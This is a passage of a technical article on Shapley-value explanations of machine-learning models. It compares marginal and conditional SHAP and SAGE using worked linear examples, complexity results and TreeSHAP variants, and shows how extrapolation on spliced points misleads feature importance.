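with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. The model's true average output is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$.

| Treatment of withheld features | Nothing known | Only $x_2 = 1$ known |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional draws | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Joint marginal draws | 1.8 | 1 |
| Separate draws | 1 | 1 |
| Means | 0 | 0 |

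When no feature values are known, drawing the features jointly gives the right average prediction, because each draw is a row of the data. Drawing them separately loses the 0.8 that comes from the correlation, so the starting point is wrong and the shares add up to the wrong total. Using the means loses both the 0.8 and the variance of $x_1$.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose sampling method from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, uses joint draws, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Covert and colleagues give quantitative input influence (QII) as an example of a method that uses separate draws, and note that these are even more likely than joint draws to create inputs unlike any real data. Using feature means requires only one model evaluation per coalition. For a linear model, this gives exactly the marginal version, even when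 the features are dependent, but a categorical feature such as occupation has no mean.

### What independence buys in exact computation

Sampling only estimates Shapley values. Computing them exactly seems to require all $2^d$ coalitions, but independence allows a shortcut for some models. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when features are independent, exact Shapley values are no harder to compute than the model's average output, apart from a modest amount of extra work.

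Their proof uses the fact that the Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition. To find the value of feature $i$, it is enough to know, for each size $k$, the sum $v_k$ of the values of all coalitions of $k$ other features, once with feature $i$ known and once with it withheld. Pick a positive number $z$. For each of the other $d-1$ features, independently, use the known value with probability $z/(1+z)$ and otherwise draw a value from the feature's own distribution. The model's expected output under this scheme is

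$$E_z[f] = \frac{1}{(1+z)^{d-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} z^k v_k$$

Each value of $z$ gives one equation in the $d$ unknown sums, so $d$ different values are enough to solve for them. With 20 features, this means computing 40 expected outputs instead of evaluating about a million coalitions.

The shortcut helps only if the expected output is itself easy to compute, as it is for linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units is #P-hard, even when features are independent. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so no algorithm can compute these values in polynomial time unless P = NP.

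When features are dependent, conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for the simplest models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that simply returns the value of one feature, under a naive Bayes distribution in which the other features depend on that one and are otherwise unrelated. They prove that even deciding whether that feature's conditional Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. In the marginal version, the feature gets the whole difference between its value and its mean, and the others get zero. Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove that the conditional version is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of data rows, although averaging a model over such a table is easy.

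The marginal version stays easy to compute even when the features are dependent. With a single background row, each withheld feature has only one possible value, so there is no dependence to model and the shortcut applies. Averaging the results over all background rows gives the marginal Shapley values for the dataset.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extend this beyond tables of data in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They prove that marginal Shapley values take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and additive tree ensembles when the features follow a hidden Markov model, which allows dependence through a chain of unobserved states. For the same models, the conditional version is NP-hard on a data table and #P-hard under a hidden Markov model. So at least for these models, ignoring the dependence between known and withheld features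 makes the calculation fast, even if all other dependence is kept.

For other models, removing that link does not make the calculation tractable. Marzouk and colleagues find that it is hard in both versions for ensembles in which trees vote for a class and for several kinds of neural network. For some of these models, it remains hard when the withheld features take a single fixed reference value, because of the number of coalitions. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) assume independence throughout and find that Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for one decision tree but are #P-hard for a voting ensemble, even if every tree is tiny. The problem is tractable if the number of trees is small. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find a similar difference for models that add up functions of one feature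 each. If every feature takes its values from a short fixed list, the calculation is easy for the sum but #P-complete for a yes-or-no decision based on whether the sum passes a threshold. Both papers justify assuming independence as common practice, with KernelSHAP as an example.

Marzouk and colleagues also state results for global Shapley values, which they define as the plain average of the local values. As the previous section showed, that average is zero for every feature in both the marginal and conditional versions, so the global results for those two versions have little practical use. For mean absolute SHAP, the local results are the useful ones, because one can compute the exact values for each row and then average their absolute values. Marzouk and colleagues leave SAGE to future work.

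### Two algorithms called TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a family of fast algorithms for decision trees and tree ensembles. Its two main variants treat withheld features differently. The marginal variant, usually called interventional TreeSHAP, processes the background rows one at a time and averages the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced this variant as Independent Tree SHAP and describes it as enforcing independence between the known features and the rest.

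The older variant, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data. It sends the point down the tree, taking the point's own branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on a withheld feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Its inventors meant this to give the conditional expectation, and some papers still class the method as conditional.

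Van den Broeck and colleagues show the error with a dataset of six rows and two binary features. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur twice, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occur once. Suppose a tree computes $x_1 + x_2$ by splitting on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$, and we want to explain its prediction of 2 at (1, 1).

The algorithm returns the conditional expectation when only $x_1$ is known, but the marginal expectation when only $x_2$ is known. In the first case, it takes the branch for $x_1 = 1$, where two of the three training rows have $x_2 = 1$, and returns $1 + 2/3 = 5/3$. In the second case, the first split is on $x_1$, which is unknown. Three training rows went down each branch, so the algorithm returns the average of 1 and 2, which is 3/2. The conditional expectation is again 5/3.

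The average prediction is 1, so the two shares must add up to 1. The path-dependent shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac53-1\right)+\left(2-\tfrac32\right)\right] = \tfrac{7}{12},\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac32-1\right)+\left(2-\tfrac53\right)\right] = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

The marginal and conditional versions both give 1/2 to each feature because the two features play identical roles in the model and the data. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first makes the same predictions, but its path-dependent shares are swapped.

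*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) traces the error to an assumption that the probabilities follow the structure of the tree. The weights at a split depend on the splits above it but not on known features that appear only further down. In the example, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ makes $x_1 = 1$ more likely, but the algorithm has not yet reached $x_2$ when it weights the branches for $x_1$.

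*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that, however large the training set, path-dependent TreeSHAP can converge to values that match neither the marginal nor the conditional version, though it agrees with the marginal version when features are independent. The paper constructs two trees that make identical predictions and whose first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so a training algorithm could plausibly have produced either one. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different features first in the two trees for at least 27% of data points. There is also no fast, exact fix, because computing the conditional version exactly is #P-hard on a table of data.

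The path-dependent variant is attractive because it is fast. Its running time per tree is proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth, while the marginal variant's is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of background rows. For a tree of depth 6 and a background set of several hundred rows, the number of leaves is multiplied by 36 in the path-dependent variant and by several hundred in the marginal one.

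### Defaults in current software

| Software | What it computes | Treatment of withheld features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package, KernelSHAP | local values | marginal |
| SHAP package, tree explainer | local values | marginal if the user supplies background data, otherwise path-dependent |
| shapiq, tree explainer | local values and interactions | path-dependent by default |
| sage | SAGE | marginal |
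| xplainfi | SAGE | marginal or conditional, as the user chooses |

According to SHAP's documentation, the package's default for trees changed in version 0.47 from the marginal variant to "auto", which chooses between the marginal and path-dependent variants based on whether the user supplies background data. Supplying this data therefore changes which quantity the package computes, not just how precise the estimate is, and neither variant is the conditional version. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background rows and limits explanations of predicted probabilities and log loss to the marginal variant. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, is path-dependent unless the user selects the marginal mode.

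These defaults carry over to global summaries. Two people can compute mean absolute SHAP for the same tree ensemble and data and get different importances because only one of them passed a background dataset to the explainer.

The original Python package for SAGE, sage, uses marginal sampling. Burk and colleagues note that it has no dedicated interface for conditional sampling, but users can supply a separately trained surrogate model to do it. Their R package, xplainfi, has separate functions for marginal and conditional SAGE. The conditional function needs a sampler, such as one that assumes normally distributed features or one built from random forests. The Python package fippy also offers both. The R package shapr computes conditional Shapley values for single predictions. One of its methods for estimating conditional distributions uses decision trees and is suitable for a mix of numerical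 and categorical features.

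## How much do the numbers change when features are correlated?

For a linear model with two correlated features, both versions have short exact formulas that differ by a single term. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$

where the features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The measure is SAGE with squared loss, with the model's own output in place of the outcome. In the conditional version, these are the Shapley effects before dividing by the variance. The formulas also hold for real outcomes if the model is the best possible one. Its remaining error then adds the same amount to every coalition's expected loss and cancels.

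### The two formulas

When no feature is known, the prediction is 0 and the expected loss is the variance of the output:

$$V = b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2r\,b_1b_2$$

When both are known, the loss is 0. Both versions therefore divide the same total, $V$, and can differ only in how they split it. With two features there are two orderings, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[v(\{1\}) + V - v(\{2\})\right]$$

In the marginal version, knowing only $x_1$ means averaging over $x_2$ as if it were unrelated. Its mean is 0, so the prediction is $b_1x_1$ and the error is $b_2x_2$, which has an expected square of $b_2^2$. This gives $v(\{1\}) = V - b_2^2$, and likewise $v(\{2\}) = V - b_1^2$. Substituting both,

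$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2$$

The correlation appears here even though the marginal version ignores it when filling in $x_2$. The loss compares predictions with the outputs at real data points, where the features are still correlated.

In the conditional version, knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $rx_1$. The prediction is then $(b_1 + rb_2)x_1$, and the value of the coalition is the variance of that prediction, $v(\{1\}) = (b_1+rb_2)^2$. In the same way, $v(\{2\}) = (b_2+rb_1)^2$. The result is

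$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2 + \frac{r^2}{2}\left(b_2^2 - b_1^2\right)$$

The versions differ only in the last term. Through this term, modelling the dependence takes credit from the feature with the larger coefficient (ignoring sign) and gives the same amount to the other. The amount is proportional to the square of the correlation. It is 4.5% of the difference between the squared coefficients at a correlation of 0.3, 12.5% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 0.9.

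Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, proved the conditional formula for any number of normal features:

$$\phi_j = \frac1d\sum_{u\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(X_j,\; \sum_{k\notin u} b_kX_k \,\middle|\, X_u\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid X_u)}$$

Each fraction is the output variance that feature $j$ explains once the features in $u$ are known. Iooss and Prieur later wrote out the two-feature case, which matches the formula above when the variances are 1.

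The marginal formula holds for any number of features and any distribution with finite variances. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, studied the game in which a coalition is worth the variance of the sum of its members. They proved that each member's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. In the marginal SAGE game for a linear model, a coalition is worth $V$ minus the variance of the terms outside it. A feature adds the same amount in one game as it does in the other with the ordering reversed, so the averages over all orderings are equal and

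$$\phi_i^{\text{marg}} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(b_iX_i,\, f(X)\right)$$

### Three pairs of coefficients

At a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give:

| Coefficients | Total | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | (2.72, 1.28) |
| (1, 1) | 3.6 | (1.8, 1.8) | (1.8, 1.8) |
| (1, −2) | 1.8 | (−0.6, 2.4) | (0.36, 1.44) |

For the model with coefficients (2, 0), used in the worked examples in earlier sections, the conditional version gives the unused feature 32% of the total. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) simulates this case with three added independent features, one of which the model also uses. Over 60 runs of 500 data points each, the estimates for the correlated pair were 2.77 and 1.25 in the conditional version and 4.01 and 0.00 in the marginal version, close to the exact values.

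The conditional split follows from how much variance each feature explains on its own. $x_1$ explains all 4 units, including the 2.56 that $x_2$ explains. Each feature gets half of the shared 2.56, and $x_1$ also gets the 1.44 that only it explains. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) illustrates this with two overlapping areas whose overlap is divided equally. It traces the rule to LMG, a measure for linear regression that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold published in 1980. LMG averages the rise in $R^2$ when a variable enters the regression, over all possible orders of entry.

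The drawing of overlapping areas can't represent every case, because two features can explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. With coefficients (1, −2) and a correlation of 0.5, $x_1$ alone explains nothing and $x_2$ alone explains 2.25, but together they explain 3. The Shapley calculation still works and gives each feature half of the extra 0.75.

For two features with equal coefficients, the marginal and conditional versions agree at every correlation. Each feature's share is 1 when the features are independent and 1.8 when their correlation is 0.8, because the terms then rise and fall together and the output varies more. With three features, the two versions can differ. Suppose a model adds $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent of each other and each has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_2$. The marginal shares are 1.6, 2.2 and 1.6, while the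 conditional shares are about 1.45, 2.51 and 1.45. The conditional version moves credit to $x_2$ because $x_2$ carries information about both other features.

### Why a marginal share can be negative

In the third row the model is $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the marginal version gives $x_1$ a share of −0.6. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ is unknown, the correlation of 0.8 means that $x_2$ is probably near 0.8, so the output is probably near $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. The marginal version fills in $x_2$ with its average of 0 and predicts +1, which has the wrong sign. Over all data points, the expected loss rises from 1.8 with no features known to 4 with only $x_1$ known, so $x_1$ contributes −2.2 when it joins first. When it joins second, it removes the remaining loss of 1. The average of −2.2 and 1 is −0.6.

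Here the loss compares the model with its own output, so the negative share doesn't come from an error in the model, unlike the negative SAGE value in the earlier section on global measures. In a two-feature linear model, a marginal share is negative when one term partly cancels a larger term it is correlated with. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a natural interpretation for investment portfolios, where an asset is rewarded with a negative share of the variance for hedging against the others. In one of their examples, the second of two returns is always −2 times the first, and the shares are −1 and 2. The shares in the third row approach these values as the correlation approaches 1.

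A negative number is harder to use as a measure of how much a model relies on a feature. Changing $x_1$ changes the output of $x_1 - 2x_2$ just as much as it would if the features were independent. Owen and Prieur raise a related objection to an older family of variance measures that can also be negative. A feature the model uses then ranks below an unused one, which has an importance of zero. The same happens with marginal SAGE if we add an unused feature to the third model.

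### The same models under mean absolute SHAP

In a linear model, correlation between features does not affect the marginal local SHAP values. With standard normal features, mean absolute SHAP is therefore always about $0.80\,|b_i|$ for a feature with coefficient $b_i$. With coefficients (2, 0), this is 1.60 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

For the same model at a correlation of 0.8, the formula in the first section gives conditional local values of $2x_1 - 0.8x_2$ and $0.8x_2$. The variance of the first is $4 + 0.64 - 2.56 = 2.08$, so its standard deviation is about 1.44 and its mean absolute value is about 1.15. The mean absolute value of the second is about 0.64.

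For general coefficients, the conditional local value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1(x) = \left(b_1 + \frac{r b_2}{2}\right)x_1 - \frac{r b_1}{2}\,x_2$$

and swapping the subscripts gives the value of $x_2$. The same steps then fill in the rest of the table.

| Coefficients | SAGE, marginal | SAGE, conditional | Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | Mean absolute SHAP, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2.72, 1.28) | (1.60, 0) | (1.15, 0.64) |
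| (1, 1) | (1.8, 1.8) | (1.8, 1.8) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.88, 0.88) |
| (1, −2) | (−0.6, 2.4) | (0.36, 1.44) | (0.80, 1.60) | (0.21, 0.86) |

SAGE values are in squared units, so only the pattern within each pair is comparable across measures. For the first model, the choice between the marginal and conditional versions matters more than the choice of measure, since $x_2$ gets zero under both marginal measures and about a third of the sum under both conditional ones.

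For the second model, the marginal and conditional versions give the same SAGE values but different mean absolute SHAP values. At the point (1, −1), the marginal local values are 1 and −1, while the conditional ones are 1.8 and −1.8. Such differences cancel when SAGE averages over the data, but they remain in the average of the absolute values. The two versions of SAGE can therefore match even when the local values for individual predictions differ.

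The choice between mean absolute SHAP and SAGE matters most for the third model. With marginal sampling, $x_1$ is half as important as $x_2$ by mean absolute SHAP but has negative importance by SAGE. With conditional sampling, $x_1$ is a quarter as important as $x_2$ by either measure.

### Properties that change

Some differences between the versions of SAGE don't depend on the model being linear. Covert and colleagues list most of them in an appendix on SAGE under marginal sampling.

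| Property | Marginal SAGE | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| The values add up to the model's reduction in loss | yes | yes |
| An invertible change of units, such as taking logarithms, has no effect | yes | yes |
| An unused feature gets zero | always | not if it carries information about the output |
| Two features that determine each other get equal values | not in general | always |
| Values against the model's own output, under squared loss, are never negative | no | yes |

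If two features determine each other, as with a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, the symmetry axiom gives them equal conditional Shapley values. Knowing either one gives the same conditional distribution for everything else, so both add the same amount to every coalition, whatever their coefficients are. The marginal version runs the model on inputs in which the two temperatures disagree, and the result depends on how the model uses each one.

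The marginal version always gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional version is guaranteed to do so only if learning the feature's value never changes the model's expected output, whichever other features are already known. This condition holds whenever the feature is independent of all the others.

The two properties conflict when a model uses only one of two identical features. Equal treatment requires both to get the same value, and the rule for unused features requires the unused one to get zero. The used feature would then also get zero, which is impossible if the two together account for a positive total.

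Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the game. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features in a US health survey: age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They computed conditional local values with body mass index as a fifth feature, although the model did not use it. Body mass index received credit, and the importance of the other features fell. In the marginal version, an unused feature gets zero and does not change the other values.

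### What carries over to other distributions

The marginal formula requires only that the model be a sum of one-feature terms, $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. The terms can be nonlinear, because the theorem of Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues applies to any random variables with finite variance. The marginal share of feature $i$ is the covariance of $g_i(X_i)$ with the model's output.

The conditional formula depends on more than the correlation. For two features with variance 1 and a linear model, the general form is

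$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2 + \tfrac12\left[b_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E[X_2\mid X_1]) - b_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E[X_1\mid X_2])\right]$$

For normal features, both variances in the brackets equal $r^2$. Owen and Prieur work out two other cases. The normal formula still holds for uniform features whose conditional means are linear. For exponentially distributed features with a similar form of dependence, the conditional means are curved, and Owen and Prieur's result implies that the conditional version moves a third more credit at the same correlation.

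The two versions can give different results even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the model returns $x_2$. The correlation between the features is 0, but $x_1$ determines the output, so the conditional version gives half the variance to each feature, while the marginal version gives all of it to $x_2$. Correlations near zero are therefore weak evidence that the choice of version doesn't matter.

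### What carries over to other models

The shift of credit from the larger coefficient to the smaller is specific to the two-feature linear case. Owen and Prieur derive the conditional shares for the exponential of a linear function of two normal features. For $\exp(2x_1 + x_2)$, their formula gives $x_1$ 68% of the variance when the features are independent. This rises to 71% at a correlation of 0.5 and 73% at 0.8, then falls to 68% at 0.9 and 50% at 1. The marginal share for this model moves in the opposite direction.

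| Share of $x_1$ | Independent | Marginal, $r=0.8$ | Conditional, $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| $\exp(2x_1+x_2)$ | 68% | 51% | 73% |

Modelling the dependence moves credit away from $x_1$ in the linear model and toward it in the exponential one. Most of the exponential model's variance comes from rare points where both features are high. When only $x_1$ is known and it is high, the conditional version combines it with values of $x_2$ that are likely to be high too, so it predicts a very large output. This removes 70% of the squared error. The marginal version combines the high $x_1$ with ordinary values of $x_2$, predicts far too little, and removes only 3%. With $x_2$ alone, it removes almost nothing. Nearly all the reduction therefore comes from adding the second feature, whichever one that is, so the marginal version splits the credit almost equally.

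Even in linear models, a stronger correlation need not bring the conditional shares closer together. Owen and Prieur write that with two normal features the shares move steadily toward one half as the correlation strengthens in either direction, but this holds only when the two terms reinforce each other. In $x_1 - 2x_2$, the terms offset each other when the correlation is positive. The conditional share of $x_2$ is 80% when the features are independent, 87.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 80% again at 0.8, and it then falls toward 50% as the correlation approaches 1.

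Correlation can also change the share of a feature that is independent of all the others, if the model includes interactions. Iooss and Prieur prove that such a feature's share of variance stays the same in absolute terms if the model only adds its effect to theirs. They also analyse $x_1 + x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are correlated and $x_2$ is independent of both. With standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give conditional shares of about 0.79, 0.61 and 0.61, compared with 1, 0.5 and 0.5 when all three are independent. The marginal shares stay at 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The conditional share of $x_2$ rises by about a fifth because $x_1$ carries information about $x_3$, which helps to predict $x_2x_3$ only when $x_2$ is known.

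## When does the independence assumption give a misleading picture of a model?

When features are dependent, the marginal calculation splices together many points that are unlike any real case. The model's output at these points can be arbitrary because the training data contained nothing similar. Even where the output is sensible, rare combinations of feature values can dominate the averages and obscure how the model behaves on real data.

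### Spliced points

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training data. If a combination of feature values never appears in that data, the model's output for it doesn't affect the training error. That output then depends on the type of model and on chance factors in training, such as random starting values.

Some spliced points are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a model whose inputs include the brightness, width and length of a flash of light, and a density calculated from those three. A spliced point can have a density that doesn't match the other three values.

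Splicing can produce unrealistic inputs even when the dependence between features is not exact. Two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9 differ by less than 1.34 in 99.7% of real cases, but about a third of points spliced from two cases have a larger gap. The problem is easy to see in images, because a splice of two handwritten digits is rarely legible. Frye and colleagues found that in the marginal calculation, pixels contributed little to a digit classifier's output until most of the image was known, while in the conditional calculation far fewer pixels had to be known.

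### Identical features, different explanations

Suppose a dataset contains the same standardised temperature twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every case. The models $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$ and $12x_1-10x_2$ then make identical predictions on all real data. The last equals $2x_1 + 10(x_1-x_2)$, and its second term is always zero. As in the previous section, the SAGE values below use squared loss and the model's own output as the outcome, so they add up to the output's variance of 4.

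| Model | Marginal SAGE | Conditional SAGE | Marginal mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.60, 0) |
| $x_1+x_2$ | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0.80, 0.80) |
| $12x_1-10x_2$ | (24, −20) | (2, 2) | (9.57, 7.98) |

The 24 comes from very bad predictions on spliced points. When only $x_1$ is known, the marginal version of $12x_1-10x_2$ predicts $12x_1$, although the real output is $2x_1$. The expected squared error is 100, compared with 4 when nothing is known, so $v(\{1\}) = 4-100 = -96$. When only $x_2$ is known, the prediction is $-10x_2$ and the expected squared error is 144, so $v(\{2\}) = 4-144 = -140$. The share of $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12(-96+4+140) = 24$.

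These numbers do describe how the models respond when the thermometers disagree, which would be useful to an engineer. If the thermometer that supplies $x_2$ starts reading one unit too high, the output of $2x_1$ stays the same, that of $x_1+x_2$ rises by 1, and that of $12x_1-10x_2$ falls by 10. But as long as the thermometers agree, the three models behave identically, and a share of 24 in a variance of 4 is not a useful description of that behaviour.

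Coefficients like 12 and −10 can arise in ordinary regression when two features are nearly identical. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimated coefficients is about 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9, but about 14 at 0.9999. Training methods that penalise large coefficients prevent this. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice, with SHAP sometimes giving one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. However, two correlated features can have opposite effects, so opposite signs don't prove there is a problem.

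The example extends to any exact relationship between features. Frye and colleagues point out that using such a relationship to rewrite a model, without changing its output on real data, changes the marginal values but not the conditional ones. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a small change in the predictions on real data can change the marginal explanation by an arbitrarily large amount. Conditional local values are guaranteed to change no more than the predictions do. For example, if two models' predictions differ by a root mean square of 0.1 on real data, each feature's conditional local values differ by at most 0.1 on the same measure.

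The independence assumption matters when people retrain models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that the ranking of two correlated features by conditional Shapley values can flip if the features have equal effects. When the features are nearly identical, however, their conditional values are almost tied, so a flip hardly changes the numbers. The experiments don't test this because they used the SHAP package's interventional mode instead of the conditional version, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

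### How flexible models extrapolate

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) examines permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and records the rise in the model's loss. Shuffling creates the same kind of spliced point as a marginal coalition with a single withheld feature.

In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks gave the same importance ranking. When two of the features with a coefficient of 1 were given a correlation of 0.9, linear regression kept the correct order, but the forests and networks ranked these two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient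 of 1.2.

A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect. Near the data, the forest's predictions followed $x_1$. Where $x_1$ was high and $x_2$ low, there were almost no training cases, and each tree returned an average of cases from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Changing $x_2$ alone could therefore change the prediction a lot. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions from separately trained networks differed much more away from the data than near it.

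The shuffling correctly measured how these models behave on spliced points, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_2$ affects the outcome, or that it matters as much to the forest's predictions on real cases as it does on spliced points. Linear regression avoids the problem because its coefficients also determine its output away from the data, and 2,000 cases with little noise are enough to estimate them well even at a correlation of 0.9. If the features were identical, no amount of data would be enough to determine their separate coefficients.

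Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation. This time, shuffling inflated the importance of the two correlated features only in the random forest. In the linear model and the neural network, their importance stayed close to 0.167, its value when the features are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues count this as an error too, because their benchmark falls to 0.033. But that benchmark measures only what a feature adds when all the others are known, so the gap between the two values is not in itself evidence of bad extrapolation.

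Borgonovo and colleagues also trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on Boston housing data. Its $R^2$ on test data was about 0.92. For one house with a predicted value of \$6,000, the tax rate received a SHAP value of \$448,000. The calculation included a spliced version of that house with a predicted value of about −\$1 million. The model was accurate on real houses, but because it multiplied features together, its predictions were extreme for unrealistic ones. For a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data, they found that extrapolation had little overall effect, although shuffling still inflated the importance of the network's top two features.

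*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test for this problem in random forests. The test measures how far a shuffled point is from the training cases that determine its prediction, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an added feature of pure noise. In one simulation, six features formed two groups with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and two more were independent. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while shuffling that preserved the dependence ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated features. In another simulation, a correlation of 0.25 caused little inflation. The test loses power when there are many features. It also shuffles only one feature at a time, whereas a Shapley calculation replaces many at once, so a forest that passes the test could still extrapolate badly when Shapley values are calculated.

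*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that shuffling that respects dependence can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features. If two features are identical, this shuffling changes neither of them, so both get zero importance. Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem because some coalitions withhold both features.

### Outlier detection with known causes

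Frye and colleagues tested whether the marginal version could identify the known cause of a prediction. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. For each normal point, they chose a hidden value of 0 or 1 and made every feature a noisy reading of it. For the 1% of points that were outliers, they made the first five features readings of the opposite value. They then trained an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, and it classified every point correctly.

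An explanation counted as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

An outlier might have its first five features near 0 and its other 15 near 1, and a coalition might contain eight of those 15. Half of the background rows have all their features near 0. Filling in the other twelve features from one of these rows gives a point with eight values near 1 and twelve near 0, which the forest flags as an outlier. The coalition therefore looks suspicious even though it contains none of the five features that make the original point unusual. The conditional version fills in the twelve features with values near 1, and the result looks normal.

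Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but the forest correctly flagged the splices, because they break the pattern in the data. The marginal version went wrong by comparing the point with background rows that had a different hidden value. The experiment also favours the conditional version, because the outliers differ from normal points only in how their features depend on each other, and because Frye and colleagues could sample from the true conditional distributions, which they would have had to estimate with real data.

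People who read the explanations may not notice such errors. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the even less realistic variant that draws each withheld feature separately.

### Negative shares of accuracy

The decision tree mentioned earlier, which fit its data exactly but had a negative marginal value for one feature, shows a different problem. Frye and colleagues trained it on data with two binary features, interpretable as disease severity and treatment intensity, and a label for whether the patient died. Severe cases usually get intensive treatment, so intensively treated patients die more often, even though treatment slightly lowers the risk at each level of severity. Treatment had a negative marginal value but a positive conditional value.

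The following numbers, invented for illustration, have the same pattern.

| Severity | Treatment | Share of patients | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | light | 45% | 0.2 |
| mild | intensive | 5% | 0.1 |
| severe | light | 5% | 0.9 |
| severe | intensive | 45% | 0.8 |

Suppose the model gives exactly these probabilities, and we know only that a patient had intensive treatment. The marginal version weights mild and severe cases equally and predicts a 45% risk of death, below the overall average of 50%. The conditional version predicts 73%, which is the actual share of intensively treated patients who die. The measure of Frye and colleagues, described in the earlier section on global values, divides the average probability given to the true class among the features. Severity gets 0.217 and treatment −0.023 in the marginal version, compared with 0.140 and 0.054 in the conditional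 version.

Including treatment makes the model slightly more accurate, although the negative value suggests the opposite. The full model gives the true class an average probability of 0.694, compared with 0.692 for the best model that uses severity alone. The marginal version correctly shows that intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk in this model. It is misleading only as a share of accuracy, because the real outcomes reflect the link between severity and treatment and the marginal predictions do not. Extrapolation can't be the cause, because all four combinations of severity and treatment occur in the data and the model's predictions are right for each of them.

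The same problem appeared in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older than the median age. The network was 78% accurate. Its features included four weights and three lengths, all closely related. One feature had a large negative marginal value, although all the conditional values were positive. Extrapolation may have contributed, since the network never trained on an animal with the length of one abalone and the weight of another, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

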